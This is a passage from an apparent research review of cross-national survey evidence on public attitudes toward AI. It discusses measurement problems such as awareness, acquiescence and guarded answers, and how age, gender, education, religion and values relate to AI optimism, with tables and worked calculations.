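Pollsters must also decide what to do about people who do not know what AI is. Gallup first asks whether respondents have heard of it and skips the attitude questions for those who have not. The World Values Survey instead records "not heard of AI" as an answer to its question. Flanders and Nungsari give the codes and totals for all 40,960 respondents.

| Answer | Code | Respondents | Share of everyone |
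|---|---|---|---|
| Good for humanity | 2 | 19,389 | 47.3% |
| Bad for humanity | 1 | 14,414 | 35.2% |
| Not heard of AI | 0 | 4,730 | 11.5% |
| Don't know | −1 | 1,963 | 4.8% |
| No answer | −2 | 392 | 1.0% |
| Not asked or unavailable | −4, −5 | 72 | 0.2% |

Of the 33,803 people who answered "good" or "bad", 19,389 (57%) said AI is good for humanity. Those 19,389 people make up 47% of all respondents. A journalist could therefore correctly report either that most people with an opinion think AI is good for humanity or that fewer than half of all respondents do.

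The choice matters more when countries differ in awareness. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their people's values and circumstances, without using opinions of AI. The last column below is a rough calculation from the two before it, and counts people who had not heard of AI as not favourable.

| Group | Had a view, rather than not having heard of AI | Favourable, among those with a view | Favourable, counting those who had not heard |
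|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 82.5% | 65.7% | about 54% |
| Mixed: Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 87.0% | 57.3% | about 50% |
| Secular: Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 94.2% | 61.0% | about 57% |

Among people with a view, the mostly rich secular group ranks between two groups of mostly poorer countries, so the averages do not consistently rise or fall with wealth. Including people who had not heard of AI puts the secular group first. Flanders and Nungsari warn that the high figure for the religious-traditional countries represents a selected part of the population, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt.

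Nearly 80% of Ipsos respondents in India thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, but 46% of Indians told Pew they had heard of AI. If those 46% were as favourable as the Ipsos respondents, about 37% of all Indians would hold this view, and most of the others would have no opinion.

The count of people who have not heard of AI is unreliable. The World Values Survey recorded no such people in Morocco or Singapore. This is more plausible for Singapore than for Morocco, where interviewers may have recorded them as "don't know". In one country, the estimated share of people with a view changes by 32.4 percentage points depending on how "don't know" answers are treated.

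### Habits of answering and translation

People in some countries are more likely than people elsewhere to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. This would inflate apparent AI optimism in those countries in the Ipsos surveys, where respondents agree or disagree with statements. In India, 79% agreed that AI products excite them and 63% that such products make them nervous, so at least 42% agreed with both. Some of them no doubt have mixed feelings, like the people in Gallup's interviews, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result.

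One simple correction is to subtract the nervous share from the excited share, since a habit of agreeing should raise both. India's score is then +16, while the average for all 32 countries is close to zero. Indians still appear more enthusiastic than average, but by much less than the 79% figure suggests. The correction works only if the habit raises both shares by about the same amount.

Research on other subjects confirms that such habits vary between countries. *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (Harzing, 2006) compared university students in 26 countries and found major differences in how often they agreed with statements or chose the ends of a scale. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that Japanese and Taiwanese school students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than American and Canadian students, though the differences were small. A preference for the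 midpoint could explain some of the "both equally" answers in Japan and South Korea. But Germans gave that answer almost as often as the Japanese did, so it is not only an East Asian habit.

The language of a questionnaire also affects the answers. Harzing's students gave more middle answers in English and more extreme ones in their native language. A pollster who uses English in one country and the local language in another could therefore create a difference that has nothing to do with AI. Translators also have to find an equivalent for "excited", which in English can mean either eager or agitated. Flanders and Nungsari say nobody has tested whether the World Values Survey's AI question means the same thing in each language. Even Gallup names different AI tools in different countries.

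### Guarded answers under authoritarian governments

People who fear their government may hide opinions they think it would dislike. Researchers can estimate how many do so with a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups, giving one group three harmless statements and the other the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but the researchers cannot tell which respondents do.

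The gap between what people say when asked directly and when asked indirectly differs between countries. In China, more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70% did in list experiments, which ask indirectly (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024, *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*). In Russia, list experiments in early 2015 estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the result from a direct question (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017, *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*).

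Both studies measured support for rulers. Giving an opinion about chatbots is less dangerous, but it may still feel political in China, where the government promotes AI as a national goal. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 77% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI's potential benefits for society far outweigh its environmental costs, compared with 34% of Americans and 26% of Canadians. Even if Chinese respondents overstated their agreement by 40 points, the largest gap in the list experiments, the true figure would be 37%, still slightly above the American one. Fear alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but fear combined with an urban online sample and a habit of agreeing might explain most of it. Fear also cannot explain low concern in Israel or South Korea, where people criticise their governments openly.

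### How far agreement between pollsters helps

Despite these doubts, pollsters using different methods keep finding a similar order of countries. North Americans are among the least enthusiastic in the surveys by Pew, Ipsos and Public First. Gallup's wording makes an optimistic answer easier to give than Pew's does, yet Gallup still found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* lists China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the emerging economies that most consistently combine high use of AI with trust and positive feelings. It also finds that trust in AI is high in Israel and Singapore, two rich countries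 that stand out in other polls.

This agreement is weaker evidence when the pollsters' methods share a flaw. Two online panels that both miss rural India will agree even if both are wrong. Pew's face-to-face interviews are a better check. They support the contrast between Nigeria and North America, since Nigerians were less concerned and more excited. In India, they confirm that few people are worried, but they don't confirm widespread enthusiasm. Pew has no 2025 figure for China, so it can't be used to check the very favourable answers that Ipsos collects online there.

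In the World Values Survey, the secular group of countries, which includes the United States, Canada and Sweden, was more favourable to AI on average than the group containing Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Thailand and Singapore may have raised the secular group's average, so the result does not show that Americans are more favourable than Nigerians. But it does suggest that the usual ranking of countries applies better to worry about AI in daily life than to the belief that AI is good for humanity.

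## Age, gender and education

Within a country, pollsters often find that older people, women and people with less education worry more about AI, but each pattern has exceptions. Age usually makes the biggest difference. In Greece, the gap between young and old is wider than the gap between the United States and South Korea, which were at opposite ends of Pew's 2025 survey. Among Americans, the age gap has almost closed because young adults have become much more worried.

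### Age differences around the world

In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center compared adults aged 18 to 34 with those aged 50 and over. In 19 countries, including the United States, the older group was more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. The median gap across those 19 countries was 17 percentage points. The table shows 12 of these countries.

| Mainly concerned (Pew, 2025) | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–49 | Ages 50+ | Gap, oldest to youngest |
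|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18% | 45% | 59% | 41 |
| Brazil | 32% | 52% | 60% | 28 |
| Argentina | 25% | 43% | 51% | 26 |
| Italy | 34% | 41% | 58% | 24 |
| Japan | 14% | 16% | 38% | 24 |
| Poland | 24% | 35% | 44% | 20 |
| France | 25% | 31% | 42% | 17 |
| Australia | 42% | 43% | 57% | 15 |
| Britain | 31% | 35% | 46% | 15 |
| Germany | 20% | 23% | 35% | 15 |
| Israel | 14% | 20% | 29% | 15 |
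| United States | 47% | 48% | 54% | 7 |

Some of these gaps probably understate the difference between older and younger people who have an opinion. In ten of the 19 countries, including Greece, Brazil and Italy, older people were less likely to answer, and Pew's percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, including those who gave no answer. If 15% (an invented figure) of older Greeks had not answered, the 59% who were concerned would be 69% of those who did.

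Young people also tend to be more excited about AI. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

Pew found no statistically significant age difference in concern about AI in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey or South Korea, although the Economics Observatory, a British website, says that older adults were more worried in every country Pew surveyed. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, one reason may be that few people of any age know much about AI. No more than 20% of adults under 35 in those countries had heard a lot about it. That can't be the reason in South Korea, where 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

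Young people are sometimes the more worried group. In the Ipsos surveys, which ask about excitement and nervousness separately, people under 35 are both the most excited about AI products and the most nervous about them. Older Europeans are more uneasy about AI in daily life, but younger ones seem to be more afraid of its effect on employment. The Next Web (2026) reports a European Commission survey of 18 member states in which younger, poorer and less educated people were the most afraid of AI displacing jobs.

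Young people's views of AI also differ between countries. In GlobeScan's polling, 12% of Gen Z in Japan and Thailand called AI's dangers "very serious", compared with 24% in Germany and 40% in the United States and India.

The charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten countries in Africa and South Asia. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to the South African website Stuff. The researchers write in *What Will AI Do for Us?* (allAfrica, 2026) that respondents appeared more optimistic than their Western peers about AI's effect on their work prospects and social lives. The survey included nobody over 35, so the results cannot show whether young people in these countries are more hopeful than older people there.

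The Pew survey of 37 countries that Lippert presents includes a chapter on young people. The Russian summary of the survey lists Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia as countries where concern is growing among young adults. In 2025, older people in these five countries were more concerned than younger people, by 12 to 28 points. Those gaps will have narrowed unless older people's concern rose just as fast.

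### The change among young Americans

The United States has the longest record of how each age group's views have changed. The table gives the share of Americans who were mainly concerned, as McClain and Park (2026) report in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Mainly concerned, United States | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
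| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. After 2024 the groups diverged. By 2026, concern had risen by another 16 points among adults under 30 and by four among those aged 30 to 49. It had fallen by nine points among those aged 50 to 64 and was unchanged among those aged 65 and over. The share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

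Gallup found a similar change with a different question, so Pew's wording does not explain it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series of surveys with Bentley University, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In 2023 young adults were ten points less likely than the public as a whole to hold this view (30% against 40%), and by 2026 they were eight points more likely (47% against 39%).

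*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Ballard that younger Americans were more likely than older ones to trust AI. This pattern had reversed by February 2026, when young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to McClain's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). That comparison may exaggerate the difference in outlook, because unsure respondents do not count toward the negative share, and older people were more often unsure, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports.

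Young Americans have also become more worried about jobs. In 2024, 61% of under-30s told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 73% said so in 2026. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the share rose from 62% to 75% in one year. The share of young adults who expected AI to increase the number of jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

Fear for jobs does not explain concern at every age. Americans aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses (63%), yet were among the most concerned about AI. Among those aged 50 to 64, 72% expected job losses, almost the same share as among the young, but their concern had fallen.

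Distrust of companies may be another reason. Gallup found that the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Trust among all adults fell much less, from 31% to 27%. Pew's earlier surveys found that most adults under 30 think AI will reduce creativity and human connection. Most of them use chatbots, but they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it.

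### Life stage, generation or use of AI

Young people may see AI differently from older people because of their stage of life, for instance if they are looking for a first job. The difference may also come from having grown up with different technology, in which case their generation would keep its views as it ages. A third possible explanation is that young people use AI more.

A single survey cannot separate the effects of life stage from those of generation, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born around 2001. Repeating the survey helps, but events between the surveys may also have changed people's minds, whatever their age. A person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so a steady trend could come from ageing, from new generations replacing old ones or from the events of the time. More surveys of the same kind cannot settle which without an assumption about at least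 one of the three.

Concern about AI among Americans aged 18 to 29 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Life stage alone can't explain the rise, because people in that group are always at about the same stage of life. New members of the group can't explain it either. The group covers 12 years of birth, and only two of those are replaced over two years. Even if every newcomer had been mainly concerned and nobody else had changed their mind, the share would have risen only to 49% (ten-twelfths of 39% plus two-twelfths of 100%). If a more plausible 60% of newcomers were concerned, it would have reached about 43%. Many Americans already in their twenties must therefore have become more worried.

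It is still unclear why events affected the young most. The reason may be their life stage, if they were applying for the junior jobs that AI seemed to threaten, or their generation, if growing up with social media had made them suspicious of technology companies. Surveys in the 2030s could help to distinguish the two. Life stage is the better explanation if people now in their twenties worry less once they have settled careers and the next group of young adults is worried in turn, whereas generation is the better explanation if those now in their twenties stay worried into middle age.

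People of the same generation probably don't share an attitude to AI worldwide, because the age at which concern rises sharply differs between countries. In Japan, the big increase comes at around 50, with 14% of the youngest group concerned, 16% of the middle group and 38% of the oldest. In Greece, it comes at around 35. If growing up with the internet made people comfortable with AI, for example, it seems to have done so for middle-aged Japanese but not for middle-aged Greeks.

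Young people use AI more than older people. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries for YouGov in late 2025. In Spain, 70% of people aged 18 to 24 used AI at least once a week for personal or leisure activities, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In Britain, the chance of using AI weekly fell by about half a percentage point with each year of age, after controlling for gender, education, work, social class and party support. That is a difference of about 20 points between otherwise similar people 40 years apart in age.

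Heavier use might explain why young people in many countries are less worried about AI, but it does not explain well why young Americans have become more negative while continuing to use it. Some may have seen its faults firsthand, and others may use it because their studies or employers require it.

### Differences between women and men

Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI in some but not all of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, a 15-point gap as large as the one between Britons under 35 and those aged 50 and over. In the United States, 42% of women and 54% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on society, according to the Economics Observatory, and women were less comfortable with every use of AI that Pew asked about.

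English and colleagues found clear gaps between men and women in expectations of AI's effect on the economy. In the Netherlands, 42% of men but only 22% of women thought it would be positive. The gap was 15 points in Poland, 14 in Australia and Britain and 13 in Italy. The gaps were somewhat smaller for AI's effect on society, ranging from seven points in Poland and Spain to 14 in the Netherlands. All 12 countries are in Europe or North America except Australia, which is culturally close to them, so the results provide little evidence about women and men in Africa or Asia.

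These gaps are also differences in the share of people who answered "positive". A woman who does not choose "positive" may expect harm, expect no effect, or not know, so Dutch women may be much less enthusiastic than Dutch men without being much more afraid.

### Explanations of the gender gap

Men use AI more than women do, and people who use AI may come to like it. English and colleagues found that 32% of men and 21% of women in France used AI weekly in their personal lives. The figures were 46% and 36% in Spain, 41% and 33% in the United States and Canada, 35% and 27% in Poland, and 33% and 26% in Australia.

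Differences in use between men and women are too small to account for the gap in optimism. Polish men and women differed by eight points in weekly use and by 15 points in expecting a positive effect on the economy. Even if every weekly user expected a positive effect and nobody else did, the difference in use would explain only eight of those 15 points. If weekly users were 30 points more likely than other people to expect a positive effect, it would explain between two and three. The same calculation for Australia leaves at least half of its 14-point gap unexplained.

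Men may also know more about AI. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, they were more likely than women to have heard a lot about it. In Hungary, 49% of men had, compared with 27% of women. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) examines knowledge and particular fears more closely, but it measures use of generative AI (programs that produce content such as text and images), not optimism. The table gives the percentage of women and men in several groups who used such programs frequently.

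| Group | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they can explain AI in detail | 30.0% | 35.8% | 5.8 |
| See a risk to mental health | 11.6% | 23.5% | 12.0 |
| See a risk to data privacy | 9.5% | 15.7% | 6.2 |
| See a risk of job displacement | 10.4% | 12.7% | 2.3 |
| See a risk of losing human agency | 10.5% | 11.0% | 0.5 |
| See a risk of disinformation | 10.3% | 9.8% | −0.5 |

Men and women who know more about AI use it much more often, but men still use it more than women with similar knowledge. Among people who said they could explain AI in detail, men were almost six points ahead of women in frequent use.

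**Attitude to risk** is a more complicated explanation. If women were more cautious about any danger, women who saw a particular risk in AI should use it less than men who saw the same risk. This is true for mental health and privacy, but hardly at all for disinformation or the loss of human agency, so particular worries may matter more than a general dislike of risk. The largest gap, 12 points for mental health, is also quite uncertain, because only 490 people saw that risk and chance alone could move the gap by about seven points in either direction. The cause could also run the other way, if people who rarely use AI find its dangers easier to believe in.

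**Exposure to job loss** could make women more pessimistic if AI threatens the work they do more than the work men do. This fits the results in Poland and the Netherlands, where the gender gap is larger on AI's effect on the economy than on its effect on society. But YouGov asked about the economy as a whole, and a woman may expect it to grow while fearing for her own job. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, women and men who feared job displacement used AI about equally rarely. Women made up 54% of the people with this fear, but they were also 53% of all respondents aged 35 to 44, so the fear does not seem much more common among women. A better test would compare women and men in the same occupations.

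Trust is closely linked to optimism about AI. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it effectively. In Greece, 51% of excited people had this trust, compared with 16% of concerned people. These figures do not show whether trust leads to optimism or the reverse. They also do not show whether women trust governments or companies less than men do, which would have to be true for distrust to explain the gender gap.

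### Education, internet use and awareness

In about half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. School systems differ, so Pew matches qualifications using the United Nations' International Standard Classification of Education. In middle-income countries, Pew's more educated group includes everyone who has completed upper secondary school, while in high-income countries it includes only people with some education beyond secondary school.

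A Kenyan and a German whose education ended with secondary school would therefore be in different groups. This division makes sense within each country, since a secondary certificate is a greater distinction in Kenya than in Germany, but it means that education gaps in poor and rich countries compare different kinds of people. In several countries, less educated people were also less likely to answer the question.

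Poushter and colleagues found similar differences by internet use. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. Education, internet use and age are closely related, but Pew reports results for each separately. A 25-year-old graduate who is always online is in the less worried group in all three comparisons, so the comparisons cannot show which of these characteristics matters.

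Age alone could account for much of the gap in concern between constant internet users and other people in Greece. Suppose that 60% of constant users are under 35, 30% are aged 35 to 49 and 10% are older, while the shares among everyone else are 15%, 25% and 60%. These shares are invented, but they roughly reproduce the level of concern in Greece as a whole. If internet use made no difference within an age group, about 30% of constant users and 49% of the others would be concerned. Age would then account for 19 points of the 32-point gap. Age may also explain some of any difference by education, since older Greeks left school when fewer people went on to university.

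In Britain, English and colleagues found almost no difference in weekly AI use between people with and without degrees. Graduates used AI more at work (34% against 13%), while non-graduates used it more in their personal lives (28% against 23%). But graduates are also more likely to have jobs, and to have jobs that involve AI. In a model that held employment, social class, age and other characteristics equal, graduates were about 12 percentage points less likely than non-graduates to use AI weekly. Education may therefore increase AI use mainly through the work people do. It would take a similar model of optimism to tell whether education itself makes people less worried about AI.

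In many countries, Poushter and colleagues found more excitement about AI among people who had heard a lot about it than among those who had heard less. The relationship is reversed between countries, with awareness highest in rich ones such as the United States, where concern is also high. Concluding from national averages that learning about AI makes people afraid of it would be an ecological fallacy.

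People who know about AI do not necessarily use it. In France, 66% of people told YouGov that they knew a great deal or a fair amount about AI, but only about a quarter used it weekly in their personal lives. English and colleagues conclude that people who avoid AI do so by choice, not simply because they are uninformed.

### How these gaps compare with gaps between countries

The United States and South Korea were at opposite extremes of concern about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, 34 points apart. Greece's age gap is wider, at 41 points, and its gap by internet use is almost as wide, at 32. But Greece is an extreme case. The median age gap is 17 points and Britain's gender gap is 15, each about half the difference between the United States and South Korea.

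Comparing extremes also gives too much weight to a few countries. A fairer measure is how much of the variation in people's answers a characteristic accounts for. In a rough calculation from Pew's figures, with each country counted equally, nationality accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether people are mainly concerned about AI. This is close to the 5 to 7% that Bautista and colleagues found with other questions. Age and gender each account for about 2% of the variation within Britain, while age accounts for about 10% within Greece. Much of the disagreement within countries is between people of the same age and gender.

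Differences in age and gender makeup explain little of the gap between countries. Gender can explain almost none of it, since nearly every country has about as many women as men. Age can explain a little. The median gap in concern between over-50s and under-35s is 17 points. If over-50s made up 55% of adults in one country and 25% in another, with correspondingly fewer under-35s in the first, this gap would make concern about five points higher in the older country.

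Education would often have the opposite effect, because poorer countries tend to have fewer educated people and so should be more concerned. In the Melbourne study, differences between countries also remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

People of the same age differ greatly between countries. In 2025, Americans under 35 were more concerned than people aged 50 and over in 12 of the other 18 countries with a significant age gap, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and their concern has since risen further. Brazilians were more concerned than Germans in every age group, although Brazil has the younger population. If Brazil had the same share of older people as Germany and each age group kept its present views, the share of Brazilians who were mainly concerned would rise from 48% to just over 50%, widening the gap with Germany.

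## Religion, values and political ideology

Age, gender and education explain only a minority of the disagreement about AI within a country, and people's beliefs explain somewhat more. In two large international surveys, people's views of science in general were the best predictor of whether they called AI good. Religious people tend to be slightly less optimistic about AI, with important exceptions. The link between politics and AI optimism varies by country.

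### Opinions in 20 economies before ChatGPT

*Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020, before the release of ChatGPT. Pew described AI as computer systems designed to imitate human behaviour, and asked whether the development of AI had been mostly good or mostly bad for society. Of those who chose one or the other, 65% said good. The share ranged from 43% in France to 84.5% in India.

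Rice and Wu predicted each person's answer from several characteristics at once, so each effect in the table holds the other characteristics constant. They measured religiousness by how often people attend services and how important religion is to them, and trust by five questions about the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. The percentage-point differences are roughly calculated from Rice and Wu's coefficients.

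| Comparison | Difference in the share calling AI good | Economies with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Science has had mostly positive effects, rather than mostly negative ones | +22 points | 19 of 20 |
| Trusts all five institutions "a lot", rather than "not at all" | +31 points | 17 of 20 |
| Men, rather than women | +8 points | 13 of 20 |
| One standard deviation more education | +4 points | 11 of 20 |
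| Most religious, rather than least religious | −12 points | 11 of 20 |

Trust has the largest figure in the table, but few people trust all five institutions a lot or trust none of them, so support for science accounted for more of the differences in people's opinions of AI. Among the five institutions, trust in business leaders had the strongest link with these opinions, and trust in the military had no link. The effect of education varied between countries, and in India more educated people were slightly less likely to call AI good.

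Together, all these characteristics and the respondent's economy explained 14% or 19% of the variation in answers, depending on the statistical measure. The economy alone accounted for 5 to 7%, the same range that Bautista and colleagues found with other questions. Rice and Wu's model predicted 70% of answers correctly, but guessing "good" every time would have been correct for about 66%. The model therefore leaves out most of what makes some people more optimistic than others.

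The model explained the most variation in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States (19 to 22%) and the least in India and Malaysia (6 to 7%). Indians were so uniformly positive that there was little disagreement to explain. Malaysians were almost evenly divided, but their opinions of AI had little to do with their education, trust or view of science.

The survey dates from 2020, so its results may not describe opinions today. Age had almost no effect then, but in 2025 Pew found wide age gaps in many of the same countries. Pew changed its question between the two surveys, which may explain some of the difference, but age gaps may also have emerged only once chatbots became part of daily life.

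### Optimism about science

Rice and Wu chose a short list of characteristics to test. Flanders and Nungsari instead used a computer program to search for whatever predicts people's answers in the World Values Survey. They gave it the responses of 33,803 people in 24 countries to 287 other questions, but no information about where each person lived. The program builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a few of their answers, such as whether they use email, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Flanders and Nungsari set aside a fifth of the respondents to test the result, so a pattern counted only if it also held for people whose answers were not used to build the trees.

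Flanders and Nungsari then took pairs of people, one who called AI good for humanity and one who called it bad. The program gave the higher score to the person who called AI good in about 77% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Science optimism, the belief that science and technology make the world better, contributed far more than any other answer. When the researchers removed that question, the figure fell only to 75%, because other answers partly reveal the same outlook.

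They also built a separate model for each country and repeated this ten times, holding back different respondents each time. Science optimism was among the ten best predictors at least once in all 24 countries, and in at least half of the repetitions in 20 of them. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, was in the top ten that often in only five countries. Rice and Wu found much the same using a different survey and question in mostly different countries, so the link between science optimism and AI optimism is one of the best supported findings about these attitudes.

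Several other answers also predicted a favourable view of AI:

- support for letting experts make decisions
- a university education
- regular use of email
- openness to immigration
- confidence in social media

These are much less dependable, because the leading predictors differed greatly between countries. When Flanders and Nungsari trained the program on 23 countries at a time and tested it on the one left out, it did little better than chance in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

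Optimism about science predicts attitudes to AI better than it explains them. AI is a technology, so believing that technology improves the world comes close to believing that AI does. Part of the link may also come from people who give optimistic answers to any question about the world. The link also doesn't explain why some people are so much more optimistic about science than others.

The link between science optimism and favourable views of AI is also stronger in some countries than in others. In the ten mostly rich, secular countries, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good. The difference was 8 points in the ten countries with mixed values, such as Kenya and Peru, and there was no clear link in the four religious-traditional countries, such as Egypt and Indonesia. People in this last group had the least faith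 in science, yet those with an opinion of AI were the most favourable. Science optimism therefore cannot explain their enthusiasm.

### Eleven groups of people with similar values

People hold values in combinations, so Flanders and Nungsari also sorted all 40,960 respondents into groups with similar values and social positions. They left out the question about AI, because groups formed partly by opinions of AI would necessarily differ in those opinions. A computer program compared people's answers to 243 questions and merged the most similar respondents step by step until 11 groups remained.

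The table lists the groups from most to least favourable, counting only people who called AI good or bad. The last column is each group's share of respondents multiplied by its squared distance from the 57.1% average.

| Group | Share of respondents | Call AI good | Share × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, less trusting of institutions | 9.3% | 62.2% | 2.4 |
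| Religious and traditional, well-resourced, active in associations | 6.0% | 60.7% | 0.8 |
| Religious mainstream, well informed, involved in institutions | 12.7% | 60.6% | 1.6 |
| Religious, strict about personal morality, poorer, in favour of redistribution | 18.4% | 60.3% | 1.9 |
| Tolerant of some rule-breaking but in favour of force and order | 5.1% | 59.0% | 0.2 |
| Trusting of institutions, active in civic life | 7.7% | 56.4% | 0.0 |
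| Moderately secular, liberal and open | 8.8% | 55.2% | 0.3 |
| Highly secular, liberal and open to outsiders | 9.9% | 54.1% | 0.9 |
| Disadvantaged, rarely involved in public life | 8.3% | 53.1% | 1.3 |
| Hostile to immigrants and other outsiders | 4.9% | 51.1% | 1.8 |
| Religious, strict about family morality, but not especially authoritarian | 8.8% | 49.1% | 5.6 |

The most and least favourable groups differ by 13 percentage points, but Flanders and Nungsari calculate that group membership explains only 0.70% of the variation between individuals. The table shows why both figures are correct.

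The variation between groups is 16.8, the sum of the last column. The variation between individuals is far greater, because each person's answer counts as either 0% or 100% favourable. Someone who calls AI good is 42.9 points from the average, and someone who calls it bad is 57.1 points from it. The average squared distance is 57.1 × 42.9, or about 2,450. Dividing 16.8 by 2,450 gives 0.69%, which matches the published figure except for small differences in how respondents are weighted.

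Knowing a person's group hardly helps in guessing their opinion. Someone who guessed "good" for everybody would be right 57.1% of the time. Knowing the groups would change the guess for only one of the 11, raising the success rate to 57.2%. Even in a population split equally between the most and least favourable groups, membership would explain less than 2% of the variation in opinion.

The exact groups depend on the method. When Flanders and Nungsari repeated the sorting with equal numbers of people from each country, many respondents changed groups and the range widened to 17 points (50.5% to 67.6%). The groups still explained no more than about 1% of the variation. No version shows any sign that AI optimists hold one set of values and pessimists another.

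Both religious and secular groups appear near each end of the table, though the religious groups are closer to the extremes. Religious traditionalists in the bottom row tend to distrust AI, while those in the second row tend to trust it, so neither group's views can be generalized to religious traditionalists as a whole.

### Religiosity, denomination and traditional morality

Some studies of religion and AI measure religiosity, which is how much a person's religion matters to them and how often they practise it, whichever religion it is. Others measure denomination, which is the religion or church a person belongs to. Still others measure moral traditionalism, a strict view of matters such as sex, marriage and obedience to parents that some unbelievers hold and not all believers share.

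Most studies link greater religiosity to a worse opinion of AI. Rice and Wu modelled 20 economies separately and found that more religious people were less likely to call AI good in 18 of them, although the effect was statistically significant in only 11. The two exceptions, Japan and Spain, showed no clear effect in the other direction. The link was strongest in Malaysia, followed by Poland and Germany. In Malaysia, a rise in religiosity of about one standard deviation would lower a typical person's chance of calling AI good from 54% to roughly 43%. Most Malaysians are Muslims and most Poles are Catholics, so the link is not limited to one faith.

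*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that more religious people were also more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. In its second survey, of 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more likely to see AI as a threat. The researchers tested whether the link was due to conservative moral views, a belief that God created humans in his image, or a dislike of "playing God". They conclude that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may play a part. *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots*, an international survey of 1,263 people, found that less religious people were more positive about robots.

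Religious people may nevertheless use AI more for some purposes, since people can use it without approving of its effects. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds about how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often, despite warnings from religious leaders, including one from Pope Leo XIV against treating AI as an oracle. The correlation was 0.31 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. It remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and political views.

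The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general. Zheng and colleagues also asked people about 13 other sources of advice with no connection to AI or religion. How often they consulted these accounted for 81% of the link in the first round and 66% in the second. Regarding chatbots as a moral authority accounted for some of the rest. However, the questions about prayer, religious services, chatbots and the other sources all used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who tend to choose high numbers on any scale would appear to pray more and to consult both friends and chatbots more, which could have produced part of the result.

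AI may also affect religion. In an experiment described in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about recent advances either in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction. If the effect lasts outside the laboratory, contact with AI may make some people both less religious and more favourable to the technology.

There is less evidence about denomination. Rice and Wu cite a representative American survey from 2018 in which members of non-Christian religions supported the development of AI more than Christians did. This compares averages, so it could reflect differences in age or education. Rice and Wu also cite Mercer and Trothen, who argue that Christians object to AI for different reasons. Conservatives may see a threat to the soul and to God's central place, while liberals may worry that the technology will increase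 injustice. Both may welcome longer and healthier lives. Members of one church could therefore give the same answer in a survey for opposite reasons. (Whether religious traditions help to explain differences between East Asia and the West is a separate question.)

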